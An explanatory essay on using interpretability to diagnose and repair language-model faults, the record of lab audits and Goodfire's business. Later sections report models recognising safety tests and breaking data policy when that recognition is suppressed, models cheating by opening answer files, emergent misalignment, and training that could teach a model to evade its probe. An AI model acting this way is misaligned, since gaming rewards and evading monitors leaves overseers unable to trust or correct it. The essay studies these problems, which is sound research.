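Nearly four fifths of the papers go on to change the model, but fewer than a quarter do so after using one of the two stronger methods to find the cause. In the work on languages, researchers most often look for neurons that are especially active on one language. Zhang and colleagues call this kind of evidence correlational, since a very active component may not be necessary. The stronger methods also require more computation, and the survey describes the computation needed for detailed causal localization as prohibitive for models with over 100 billion parameters.

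These counts are approximate. Each paper has only one label per step, and Biran and colleagues' study of two-fact questions is labeled as changing nothing, although its main test was back-patching. The 78% share of papers that change the model also can't be generalized to the whole field, because Zhang and colleagues were looking for applied work. Nor is every change a repair, since switching off a model's Chinese neurons so that it answers in English counts as a change even if the model had no fault.

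Zhang and colleagues propose a minimal standard for future tests of mathematical reasoning, safety and fact editing. Each test would include a measure of success and a check for side effects. For example, researchers who strengthen a feature for arithmetic would also have to test the model's general knowledge and safety. These checks would provide some of the break rates that many studies leave out. But they suggest only comparisons between internal methods, such as scaling a feature, adding it as a vector, or retraining the weights connected with it.

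Orgad and colleagues call this "grading on a curve". Besides comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning, they ask whether changing the component has the predicted effect, and whether the finding carries over to other models without anyone having to rediscover it. The vector that corrected signs in written mathematics would fail the last test.

### From cause to released model

The next table tracks the failures described so far from diagnosis to use of a repair. A simple alternative can be a prompt, ordinary training, a document search or a check in ordinary software. "None known" means there is no public evidence that a released model uses the repair.

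| Failure | Cause found | Repair shown | Repair beats a simple alternative | Used in a released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glitch tokens | Yes | Yes | Yes, against plain splitting | Corrections to tokenizers |
| Miscounted letters | Partly | Small gain | Not tested | None known |
| 9.11 ranked above 9.8 | Disputed | On a few prompts | Not tested | None known |
| Errors in addition | Suspected | New number embedding, in small models | Yes, against one token per digit | None known |
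| Failure to learn multiplication | Yes, in a small model | Yes | No, another training method did as well | None known |
| Misaligned groups of digits | Yes, without activations | Yes | The repair is itself simple | Single-digit tokens, adopted earlier |
| Wrong signs in written mathematics | Partly | In some models | Not tested | None known |
| Wrong facts, rewritten in the weights | Partly | Yes | Yes, against fine-tuning, but not tested against document search | None known |
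| Invented claims, caught by probes | Partly | Yes | Yes, against the model grading itself | None known |
| Two-fact questions, in a finished model | Disputed | Yes | No, writing out the steps did better | None known |
| Two-fact questions, with looped layers | Yes, in small models | Yes | Not tested | None known |
| Facts hidden by fine-tuning | Yes, for forgetting that researchers caused | Yes | Not tested | None known |
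| Missed medical hazards | Partly | Small gain | Not tested | None known |
| A web agent's invented actions | Partly | Yes | Not tested | None known |

These studies aren't a random sample, so two cases out of fourteen is not an estimate of the rate. Someone may also be using one of the other repairs without reporting it.

Both entries in the last column concern the tokenizer. People design the tokenizer, so once they know what is wrong with it, they know what to change. The other faults are in what a network has learned, and finding the component responsible doesn't reveal what its weights should be. Even for the tokenizer, the published diagnosis didn't prompt every fix, since several developers had switched to single-digit tokens before Singh and Strouse published it.

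Researchers have identified causes most clearly in small models or in failures they created deliberately. In those experiments, they knew which facts were in the training data and could retrain the model with one thing changed. An engineer working on a large finished model usually has neither advantage.

For half the cases, nobody has tested the repair against a simple alternative, although the test would take little work for the web agent. This may be partly because researchers have little incentive to run such tests. Orgad and colleagues say that papers can be accepted for a new method alone, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering. A comparison would therefore do little to help a paper get accepted, and it might hurt the paper's chances if the simple alternative worked better.

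### Whether repairs should be the goal

Researchers disagree about how worrying this record is. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, and his colleagues have argued for a "pragmatic" approach. As Orgad and colleagues describe it, researchers should start from a specific problem instead of trying to reverse-engineer the whole model. They should choose a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for the problem, and use it to find out quickly whether a method helps. For debugging, the measure could be the share of two-fact questions a model gets right. If back-patching doesn't raise that share more than asking the model to write out its steps does, a pragmatic researcher would try another method.

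*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as one of six orientations in the field. Another is "ambitious" interpretability, which aims at a complete understanding of a model's mechanisms. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher who has worked at OpenAI, has defended this aim, comparing it to using a debugger instead of adding print statements to a program. A debugger can reveal that the programmer's assumptions were wrong because it isn't limited to what the programmer thought to print.

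The disagreement matters most when a repair works and nobody knows why. For example, the vector that steered the web agent became less effective when the prompt format changed. A pragmatic engineer could retrain the vector for the new format, measure again and move on. Someone with Gao's aims would want to know what the vector had changed, because software might not be able to label the next failure.

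There is also a historical argument for research with no immediate use. In 2021, Geva and colleagues proposed that MLP layers work like lookup tables. Orgad and colleagues place that work at the bottom of both their scales because Geva's team recommended no particular action and so had none to test. Yet the work helped inspire later methods for editing facts in models. Orgad and colleagues also cite the interpretability researcher David Bau, who argues that nobody can yet predict which techniques will be useful. This is a fair reason to fund exploratory work, though it doesn't mean any particular project is likely to lead to a repair.

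Researchers can pursue full understanding by training models that are easier to understand. Gao has worked on weight-sparse transformers, in which training forces most of the weights to zero so that each computation involves fewer connections. Zhang and colleagues say that models designed to be interpretable typically do worse than ordinary ones on large, complex tasks. Understanding such a model may therefore do little to help an engineer whose product runs on a conventional one.

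### Cammarata's claim about neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that conventional models may be much easier to understand than most researchers believe. He now thinks that most neurons have one main meaning. He had helped develop the usual view, that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. That view is the main reason for training sparse autoencoders.

An article in the Hindustan Times describes Cammarata's best-known example, a neuron in an image model that responds to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had taken it as evidence that models pack unrelated features together arbitrarily. Cammarata says it detects pointed shapes. It also responds to cats' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

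He explains other odd combinations by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gains new meanings that branch off from earlier ones. In his example, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, a neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Because that phrase doesn't contain "iy", the two would look unrelated to someone who didn't know this history.

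In 2023, while at OpenAI, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Using newer AI tools, he estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, his preliminary estimate is that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. (A pole is presumably the positive or negative direction of a neuron's activation.) He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, but leaves the details to a companion paper.

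Mowshowitz warns in thezvi that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. They come from different models, and one counts neurons while the other counts poles. The rise from 1.7% to 70% is a better comparison because both figures are for GPT-2 XL. With a sample of 500, the margin of error is only about four percentage points, so chance matters less than how generously the judges define a "main meaning". People can find a common theme in almost any list if they try hard enough, and "pointed shapes" is a broad theme. A stricter test would be to use each label to predict which new inputs activate the neuron, and count the mistakes.

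Nanda has a different reservation, which would apply even if all the labels were right. According to the Hindustan Times, he thinks it may be possible to understand some of what a neuron does but hard to guarantee that this understanding is complete. A neuron for pointed objects could do something different when another neuron is also active, and its label wouldn't reveal this.

Research on addition suggests that this is a practical problem for debugging. Nikankin and colleagues matched simple rules to about the same share of important arithmetic neurons in Llama 3 8B as Cammarata reports for Qwen, yet they could say little about why particular sums came out wrong. They knew roughly what each neuron did, but the errors depended on the combined effect of hundreds of neurons.

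Cammarata would probably reply that they had labelled too little of the network. He argues that each explanation limits what the neighbouring neurons can mean, as in a crossword, so understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding one part of it. He suggests that this might be most of what interpretability needs, but calls the idea "highly speculative". If he is right, engineers could read a model's own neurons without first training a sparse autoencoder, so finding where an error arises would take less work. They would still have to find a change that corrects it. A direct test would be to label all the neurons in GPT-J, use the labels to predict which sums it gets wrong by ten, and see whether an edit based on the labels repairs those sums with less damage than ordinary fine-tuning.

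## Interpretability tools in everyday model development

Suppose a company trains a new version of its assistant, and testers notice that it sometimes answers English questions in French. The developers will probably start by counting how often this happens, rather than by looking at activations. They will run a fixed set of English prompts through the new version, the old one and any checkpoints saved in between. Then someone will read the failed conversations to see what they have in common. If the conversations all mention a French city, for example, the developers can search the training data for similar prompts, remove the suspicious examples and train again. Finally, they will rerun their other tests to check whether the change broke anything else.

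Large laboratories work in roughly this way before releasing a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published with the model to describe its abilities and tests, draws on trial use by staff, automated audits of thousands of transcripts, reviews of training data, and case studies of specific faults.

Sometimes the test is flawed. In one case, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.5 speed up a program while obeying certain restrictions. The testing software kept prompting the model to look for further gains, which often led it to break the restrictions. The grader accepted these results, so the scores were too high. Anthropic stopped relying on those versions of the test.

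If the failed conversations show no obvious pattern, an internal tool might help developers decide what to search for in the data. It might also reveal a fault nobody has noticed yet, by comparing the new version of the model with the old one. Jiralerspong and Bricken liken this comparison to version control, which lets programmers review only what has changed in their code. They suggest that it could "hypothetically" have caught the excessive flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o before the public saw it. That is plausible, but the relevant feature is much easier to pick out once people know what went wrong.

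### Anthropic's audits

The wrong-language example is based on a real case. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English queries in other languages. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a new tool helped researchers find the training data responsible.

A natural language autoencoder uses two extra copies of the model. The first describes an activation in ordinary text, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. For the language fault, a description might, hypothetically, suggest that the model was treating the user as a French speaker. Engineers could then look for training examples that encourage this.

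This is the best public example of an internal tool helping with something like an ordinary bug. But Anthropic doesn't report how long the search would have taken without the tool. If the cause was English prompts paired with answers in other languages, a program that detects languages could have found them directly. The tool's descriptions can also be wrong. One attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that didn't contain it. Researchers therefore look for themes that recur across descriptions and try to confirm them by other methods.

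Most of Anthropic's other documented uses of interpretability concern safety. For the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, researchers used a sparse autoencoder trained on a middle layer to compare an early version of the model with the final one. On tests designed to elicit misbehaviour, a feature for fake or suspicious content was among those whose activity rose most between the two versions, which suggested that the model had become more likely to recognise the tests as artificial.

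The researchers then steered the model away from this feature and 13 other directions that might represent being tested. In some settings, this made it misbehave more. For example, Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to train a system on user data marked "Do Not Use", but with the suspicion feature suppressed, it used the data while acknowledging that this violated the policy. No setting made it behave worse overall than the earlier models Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. Without steering, the features predicted only a little of the variation in its behaviour from one run to the next. Anthropic concluded that it needed more realistic tests.

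The same audit used a simpler comparison, which needs only the two models' scores for the next token:

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

This gives the new model when α = 0 and the old one when α = −1. Setting α to 1 exaggerates whatever has changed, so if a token's score has risen from 2 to 3, the amplified score is 4. In the audit, the amplified model pointed out more often that it was being tested. It was also blunter, sometimes starting its reply to a mistaken user by offering "a reality check". Developers could use this method to make a rare new fault common enough to study, without training a sparse autoencoder.

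For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic again inspected the ten features that had become most active on each test. On the tests that simulated blackmail and sabotage, one of these was a feature for storytelling prose. The model may have come to treat these scenarios as fiction, but Anthropic says the significance is unclear. An engineer with such a list still has to find out which changes matter.

The Opus 4.6 card describes attribution graphs, sparse autoencoder features and related methods as "practical tools" for investigating behaviour. Its case studies include two faults that users would notice, the wrong-language answers and misreported tool results. Attribution graphs had already helped explain invented answers about familiar names, a capability failure that Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic also described to O’Reilly.

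### OpenAI's search for the features behind bad answers

OpenAI has used sparse autoencoders mainly to study why fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave much more widely. Its researchers found a feature in GPT-4o that they call a "misaligned persona". A follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined features that weakened after fine-tuning on bad advice. Several were related to acting as a helpful assistant, and the researchers found that they contributed to good behaviour. Someone investigating a lost ability rather than misbehaviour would also want to know which features had weakened.

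Comparing two models in this way can miss the cause, because the features that change most may not be the ones that produce the bad answer. It also requires a version of the model without the fault. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) avoids both problems by comparing one model's good and bad answers to the same prompt.

They estimate each feature's contribution to an answer, meaning how much less likely the answer would become with the feature at its average value. With about two million features to test, they use the gradient instead of running the model again for each one:

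contribution ≈ −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here *d* is the feature's direction, *a* is the activation at a token of the prompt, and *ā* is the average activation over many prompts. The gradient *g* shows how changing the activation would affect the model's loss on the answer, which is higher when the answer is less likely. Suppose g · d is −0.2 and the activation is 3 units above average along *d*. The contribution is 0.6, so returning the feature to its average should raise the loss by about 0.6. The researchers subtract the contribution to the good answer from the contribution to the bad one, average the differences over many pairs, and select the 100 features with the largest results.

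They tried this on a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of answers, and on one that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs inappropriately, using 148 pairs. In both cases, steering revealed more features that affected the behaviour among those selected than among the 100 whose activity differed most between two models.

The same feature ranked first in both searches. It responds to emotionally charged political writing. Strengthening it increased misaligned answers by 53% and inappropriate endorsement by 40%, so it can produce both faults. But steering with it also makes the model write violent and extreme rhetoric, which a grader would probably mark as misaligned regardless of what caused the original fault. Suppressing the feature in the faulty models is the more relevant test for a repair.

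The method is not specific to misbehaviour, so an engineer could also collect right and wrong answers to the same sum and look for features that make the wrong ones more likely. The model must sometimes get the question right for this to work. The method also examines activations only on the prompt, so it would miss a fault that develops while the model is writing.

### Google DeepMind's probes, and what the reports have in common

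Google DeepMind has published Gemma Scope, a large collection of ready-made sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma models. It has probably been more useful for other researchers' work than for fixing Gemma. Ferrando and colleagues, for example, used it to find the features for known and unknown names.

Google also seems to use probes in its products. Dan Balsam, chief technology officer of Goodfire, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that both Google and Anthropic do, and that Anthropic's probes help decide when to pass a request from a more powerful model to a less powerful one. Balsam works for neither company, and Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so this is weaker evidence than a report from Google or Anthropic. Using a probe this way does not change the model.

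| Problem | Laboratory | Kind of problem | What the laboratory did with the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented answers about familiar names | Anthropic | Capability failure | Published an explanation |
| Answers in the wrong language | Anthropic | Capability failure | Identified the training data responsible |
| Recognising safety tests | Anthropic | Safety | Called for more realistic tests |
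| Harmful answers after narrow fine-tuning | OpenAI | Safety | Steered research models |
| Inappropriate endorsement of users' beliefs | OpenAI | Safety | Steered research models |
| Risky requests | Google and Anthropic, according to Balsam | Safety | Used probes to monitor requests |

Anthropic discusses the wrong-language answers as an alignment problem, although a user would see them as a malfunction. They are also the only case in the table where the finding led directly to something engineers could change in the next training run. The focus on safety may partly reflect what laboratories choose to publish. System cards exist largely to show that a model is safe to release, and a company has less reason to explain how it fixed an arithmetic error.

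### Taking a fault to Silico

Goodfire's Silico is a commercial product in which AI agents run interpretability experiments for engineers. MIT Technology Review reported its launch on 30 April 2026. According to AInauten News' *Goodfire launches Silico, a mechanistic interpretability tool for debugging LLMs*, a summary of that report, users can look inside a model and adjust its parameters during training. Goodfire's product page, *Build AI models the way you write software*, advertises a "health check" for problems such as undertraining, as well as help finding and removing the causes of failures. The page gives no figures for how well these features work.

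Balsam illustrates the kind of fault Goodfire means with a question from WeirdChat, Transluce's dataset of questions that language models reliably answer strangely. A person at a party has had four drinks while everyone else has had eight, and asks whether to drive home as the "sober" one. Models consistently say yes. A researcher at Goodfire traced the answer to a single neuron, whose activity rose with the number of drinks but not by enough. Turning the neuron up made the model answer correctly.

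This investigation resembles the work Balsam says Silico's agents do, though he doesn't say they carried it out. An engineer would ask why the model tells this person to drive. The agent would suggest neurons that might be responsible, work out what each one responds to, test its ideas with several tools, and then look for evidence against its explanation. For the drinks question, this would presumably include turning the suspected neuron up and down. A large investigation can take a day or two. The engineer gets the result with the experiments and code behind it, and can check any step or redirect the agent.

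Balsam says that turning up the neuron had no unwanted effects, but he doesn't say which other questions the researcher tested. If the neuron just makes the model more likely to advise against driving, the model might also recommend a taxi to someone who has drunk four lemonades. To check, an engineer could vary the number of drinks from zero to eight, include soft drinks, and count how many answers the change fixes and how many it breaks. The engineer should then compare these results with those from adding an instruction or a few training examples. Balsam calls steering "cheating" as a solution because he wants a training process that produces the right neuron activity in the first place.

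He also describes some customers' projects. During one user's reinforcement-learning run, the model began starting every answer with the same token. Editing the weights restored variety without repeating the run. Such a repair would save a development team money, since long runs are expensive to repeat. Baseten, which runs AI models for other companies, is using Silico to study how models could use less memory, and Prime Intellect is using it to automate the later stages of training.

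All these accounts come from Goodfire. No outside user seems to have published figures on how many faults Silico found, or on how long the work would have taken with other methods.

### Free tools

Engineers can do much of this work on open models without paying for a platform. TransformerLens and nnsight are libraries for recording a model's activations and replacing them during a run. TransformerLens is convenient for small models, while nnsight can also run experiments on larger models hosted elsewhere. In *A peek inside the black box part 1*, one enthusiast used TransformerLens and SAELens, a library for sparse autoencoders, to study GPT-2 Small, partly because the model runs on an ordinary computer. Many of the specialised features responded to patterns of syntax instead of the subjects they seemed to represent. An engineer who trusted a feature's label without checking what the feature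 responds to could easily investigate the wrong cause.

Neuronpedia is a website where people can browse features and see which texts activate them. It hosts sparse autoencoders so that users don't have to train their own, including those from *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025), a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme that covered one Llama model and one Qwen model. It also has a demonstration of natural language autoencoders for several open models, and Anthropic has released the code for training them. Transluce's Monitor, the tool behind the Bible-verse explanation of the 9.8 and 9.11 error, similarly lets people explore a model without writing code.

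Most people who have published work using these tools are researchers, students and hobbyists. Product teams may use them too, but they have little reason to say so.

### Access, skill, computing power and time

Many companies build their products on closed models that they can reach only through the developer's interface. They can change the prompt, the documents they supply or the software that checks the answer, but they can't patch an activation or train a sparse autoencoder, so they depend on the developer for most internal debugging. An agent like Silico's doesn't solve this problem, because it also needs access to the model's internals.

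Companies that do have the weights need people who can run the experiments and recognise a misleading result. Agents could help most with this work. Balsam says that Silico handles the difficult engineering for models with over a trillion parameters, and that Goodfire's researchers have written their own judgement into its instructions. He also says users find Silico much better than other tools at choosing which experiments to run. This has not yet been measured, though he hopes to find ways to do so.

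Anthropic has published one of the few measurements of agents doing this kind of work. Its researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden motivation that produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe, and AI agents then tried to identify the motivation. Without access to the training data, agents using natural language autoencoders succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for agents using other interpretability tools. Even with the autoencoders, the agents usually failed, although the habits all had a single cause.

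Agents don't reduce the compute that each experiment needs. A natural language autoencoder writes hundreds of tokens about each activation. At 300 tokens each, describing one layer's activations for a transcript of 10,000 tokens would take three million tokens. Anthropic therefore considers the method impractical for reading whole transcripts or for large-scale monitoring during training. Agents may even increase the total compute used, because they make it easy to start more experiments. Someone also has to check the results, because an agent that tests hundreds of neurons will probably find a few that, by chance, seem to explain the fault.

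Simpler methods are often faster. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on a Stanford University website, mentions the common criticism that advanced interpretability methods are often no better than simple data analysis. Agents make simpler methods more competitive, because an agent that looks for a faulty neuron could also read ten thousand failed conversations, search the training data for mismatched languages, and prepare a new training run without the suspicious examples. If agents speed up both approaches equally, the development team will still usually try the simpler one first.

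## Whether debugging is what customers pay for

Developers usually have cheaper ways to find and fix a fault, so it isn't obvious who would pay for interpretability tools. Goodfire initially thought customers would buy them for debugging. Companies keep running into model failures they can't explain, and a business that could explain and repair those failures should be able to charge for it. If so, debugging might be the main way interpretability earns money.

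To test this claim, we have to separate three kinds of value. Customers pay for what a startup's tools do for them now, while investors pay for what they expect the startup to earn later. Laboratories also use interpretability on their own models, without selling anything. When Anthropic traced wrong-language answers to their training data, any benefit went into a better Claude, so no one could tell from Anthropic's accounts what the tool was worth.

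Goodfire uses "debugging" to mean fixing both capability failures, such as invented facts, and unwanted behaviour, such as flattery or cheating on tests. The claim that customers pay for debugging is much easier to defend if both count.

### What investors were told

Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded Goodfire in June 2024, and it raised its first $7 million two months later. Deng (2024), in *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, described the product as tools that help developers "debug AI systems", and argued that they could reduce the need for expensive retraining and trial-and-error prompting. In Goodfire's announcement of its next round, in April 2025, Ho said that nobody understood how models fail, so nobody knew how to fix them.

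By February 2026, Goodfire was offering more than debugging. Its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes two main uses for the company's platform: designing models intentionally, which includes debugging and monitoring them, and learning new science from them.

| Date | Raised | Valuation | What Goodfire offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | $7 million | Not given | Tools for debugging and editing models |
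| April 2025 | $50 million | $200 million | Ember, a platform for understanding, controlling and fixing models |
| February 2026 | $150 million | $1.25 billion | Model design and scientific discovery |

The $200 million valuation comes from Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture firm. Torrence, in *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raised a $150M Series B*, puts the total raised at $209 million.

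Investors found the debugging pitch attractive. Glein, Tu and Sirenko of DFJ Growth, which joined the 2026 round, wanted models that can be "understood, debugged, and shaped". One of their examples was a model that edits a test so that faulty code passes. Yan-David Erlich of B Capital, which led the round, had been an executive at Weights & Biases, a company that sells software for tracking training runs. In SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026), which reprints the announcement but gives the wrong amount in its headline, he recalls thousands of teams that could monitor their models but couldn't tell why the models behaved as they did. His account is useful evidence of demand, but it comes from an investor in the company and doesn't show how much those teams would have paid for an explanation.

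OpenAI has since considered buying Goodfire at a much higher price. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI's leaders spoke to the company several times in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. This suggests that a laboratory may value diagnosis very highly when something has gone badly wrong. But those models were doing something dangerous, which is different from a capability failure such as getting arithmetic wrong. The price would also cover Goodfire's researchers and everything else they might build.

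### What the price list implies

Neither Goodfire's funding announcements nor Contrary Research's profile of the company includes revenue figures, though the profile describes its business model in some detail. The published prices give some sense of scale.

Goodfire launched Ember in December 2024 as a service for running open models while reading and adjusting their features. As of August 2025, it charged $0.35 per million tokens for small models such as Llama 3.1 8B and $1.90 for larger ones such as Llama 3.3 70B. It limited each organisation to 50,000 tokens a minute. A customer who ran the larger model at that limit nonstop for 30 days would pay about $4,100, so Goodfire would need around 20 such customers to earn $1 million a year. Large customers may have negotiated higher limits, but the standard service can't have earned much from any one user. Contrary Research reports that hundreds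 of researchers were using Ember and that token use was nearly tripling every month, but doesn't give the total.

Silico, the newer product, costs companies $1,000 a month per seat, according to The Cognitive Revolution. Goodfire also sends its own research engineers to work on customers' models, and these projects can easily cost seven figures. A $1 million project brings in about as much as 83 Silico seats in a year. These projects also take up the time of scarce, expensive staff, which is a good reason to sell software that does some of the same work.

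We don't know how many seats and projects Goodfire has sold, so we can't tell which earn more. If the large projects do, what those customers want matters more than what the typical Silico user wants. In February 2026, Goodfire named Arc Institute, Mayo Clinic, Microsoft and Prima Mente as partners, and it describes its work with all but Microsoft mainly in terms of biology and medicine. A partner isn't necessarily a paying customer, and Arc is a nonprofit, so this is only weak evidence that debugging language models may not be Goodfire's largest source of income.

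Goodfire's most prominently advertised capability repair halved hallucinations in Gemma. Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model* appears to refer to this repair when it claims a cost per intervention about 90 times lower than using a language model as judge, "with no degradation in standard benchmarks". The cost claim matches the estimates by Prasad and colleagues, but they also reported a two-point drop on MMLU. In its announcements, Goodfire presents the repair as a research result and doesn't name a customer who bought it.

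The businesses that Contrary Research lists as competitors don't all sell debugging either. Reticular studies models of proteins. Wisent sells guardrails that read a model's activations and change its behaviour. Tilde, which raised $8 million, began with fine-grained control of language models and then moved towards infrastructure for training interpretability tools.

### Monitoring, steering and discovery

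Monitoring has a commercial advantage over debugging. Once engineers fix a bug, they may not need the tool again, but a monitor has to run on every request for as long as the model is in use. The best-known customer is Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, which the podcast Latent Space discusses as a case of interpretability in production. Contrary Research says that Rakuten and two other early partners, Apollo Research and Haize Labs, reported benefits including faster checks for personal data and higher scores on safety tests. It gives no figures and doesn't specify which company saw which benefit, so this is closer to a testimonial than an independent evaluation.

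Competition may keep the price of monitoring low. According to Podverse's summary of the same interview, classifiers trained directly on activations sometimes detect things better than features from sparse autoencoders do. Any company with access to its model's activations can train such a classifier. Laboratories can also build their own monitors, and Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Anthropic has done so.

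Ember's main attraction was steering, which let customers turn features up or down to make a model friendlier or more concise, or to remove its knowledge of celebrities. Haize Labs, which looks for weaknesses in AI systems, used the same controls to provoke harmful behaviour and find where a model's safeguards fail. This is probably a better use of steering than changing tone, because testers want to push the model into unusual states, while customers who want concise answers can ask for them in the prompt.

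A company selling steering has to beat prompting, which is free. Prompting did far better than steering in *AxBench*, although that comparison didn't cover Goodfire's own features for Llama. Goodfire's February 2026 announcement doesn't mention Ember.

**Scientific discovery** faces less competition from prompting, because nobody can ask a DNA model to explain its predictions in English. Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 26 of Arc Institute's Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from all domains of life. Some features corresponded to boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of genes, places where proteins attach to DNA, and viral DNA inside bacterial genomes. Contrary Research reports that most features matched known annotations well.

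That comparison fairly tests whether the features are meaningful, but it can't show that they reveal new biology, because it scores them against what biologists already know. Patrick Hsu, a co-founder of Arc, says in SVDaily that the tools extracted "novel biological concepts" that are speeding up Arc's research. He has direct knowledge of the work, but as a satisfied partner he is not an independent judge of it.

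Goodfire makes the bolder claim that it found a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. It studied a model that Prima Mente built from epigenetic data, which record chemical changes that affect how genes work. Goodfire calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering such a model. A convincing check would test the biomarkers on patients from other hospitals, whose data weren't used to build the model or choose the biomarkers. The company also advertises that a model produced about 30% more viable candidate materials when it received feedback from its own activations. Checking that claim would require making a sample of the materials and measuring their properties.

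Debugging is also part of this work. If a model detects Alzheimer's by recognising which laboratory processed a sample, it will fail on samples from elsewhere, and researchers may mistake the artefact for biology. Goodfire offers to find and remove such confounders. A medical customer may therefore be paying for both debugging and discovery in one project, and there would be no simple way to divide the revenue between them.

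**Models built to be interpretable** are another possible product. Guide Labs' Steerling-8B is one example. Basu and colleagues tested it independently on medical triage, but it performed too poorly for the test to show whether customers would value the design in a more capable model. Goodfire is also looking for a few partners who want custom interpretable models. In regulated fields such as lending, a bank might accept a somewhat weaker model if it could show how the model reached each decision.

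Debugging in the broad sense seems central to what Goodfire sells to developers of language models. Podverse's summary calls changes after initial training the company's "first big wedge" and lists cheating, flattery and noise learned during customization among the things customers might want removed. These are mostly unwanted behaviours rather than capability failures. The case that capability repairs are the main source of income is much weaker, and scientific work may well bring in larger contracts than either kind of debugging.

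### When a repair makes a model more capable

People who worry about advanced AI have another reason to care what customers buy. Tools that repair failures make models more useful, but some of the same improvements could make the models more dangerous, a side effect often called capability spillover.

Those who consider spillover a serious problem argue that developers use a model more widely once it fails less often, which brings in money for building larger models and leaves less time to solve safety problems before those models arrive. They also argue that some repairs would increase risk directly. For example, the steering vector that stopped a web agent from inventing page elements would work just as well for an agent carrying out a fraud.

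Goodfire's marketing supports the first step of this argument. Goodfire tells customers that the internals that make a model interpretable also "make it more capable". Contrary Research sees an opportunity in showing developers which training data they can leave out, so they could train a better model for the same money. Mamba's designers drew on the discovery of induction heads. Because Goodfire publishes its research freely, developers who take few precautions can use it too.

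Those who think the harm is small can point out that only the capability interpretability adds should count. Models got better at counting letters and multiplying mainly without its help, and only two of the fourteen failures in the earlier table led to fixes known to be in released models. Many customers also work far from the frontier. A better DNA model may carry biological risks, but it doesn't bring a more capable language model closer.

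The record so far is reassuring, but Goodfire is trying to change it. If Silico lets hundreds of teams find and repair faults cheaply, the effect on capabilities could grow quickly. The more a company's tools improve its customers' models, the harder it is to argue that spillover is negligible, at least when those customers include frontier laboratories.

Another defence is that the income is worth the spillover. Contrary Research describes Ho's LessWrong post from December 2023, before he co-founded Goodfire. He argued that businesses can grow much faster than nonprofits and draw on other sources of money, and that startups working on short-term safety problems would be well placed to tackle long-term ones. Goodfire has since raised $209 million, far more than its early customers could plausibly have paid. It plans discounts and grants for safety researchers who want to use Silico, and it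 is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. None of this guarantees that Goodfire will prioritise safety when a large customer wants something else.

The best evidence that the money supports safety research is an experiment, described by Booth, in which Goodfire gave models maths puzzles and a file containing the answers, which it told them not to open. Models rewarded only for correct answers learned to open the file almost every time, while those also penalised for internal activity that a probe recognised as cheating almost never did. The effect carried over to chess problems, where the model trained without the penalty looked at the answers 99% of the time and the model trained with it did so less than 1% of the time. Naomi Saphra of Boston University, who wasn't described as part of the team, told Booth that the approach "could be a breakthrough", but that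 its practical value depends on how much human effort it takes to identify the relevant patterns. The models were roughly 1/300th the size of frontier ones.

Apart from any effect on capability, the same technique might teach the model to evade the probe instead of changing its behaviour, a risk it shares with the probes for false claims. Training would then have destroyed the evidence that engineers rely on. This concern has led some researchers to reject training on internal signals altogether, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* reports that Balsam and McGrath take it seriously. Thomas Fel, a co-author of the cheating study, says retraining the probe could reveal a hidden pattern again. Retraining helps only if someone knows to look for the pattern, which is harder when the customer bought the tool to make a problem go away.

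The cheating experiment also shows why it is hard to separate safety from capability when deciding which repairs to sell. A model that can't look up the answers has to get better at maths to earn its reward. Booth reports how often the models cheated but not how many puzzles they solved honestly. If the penalty also increased the number solved honestly, it made the model both more trustworthy and more capable, and a customer could buy the repair for either reason.
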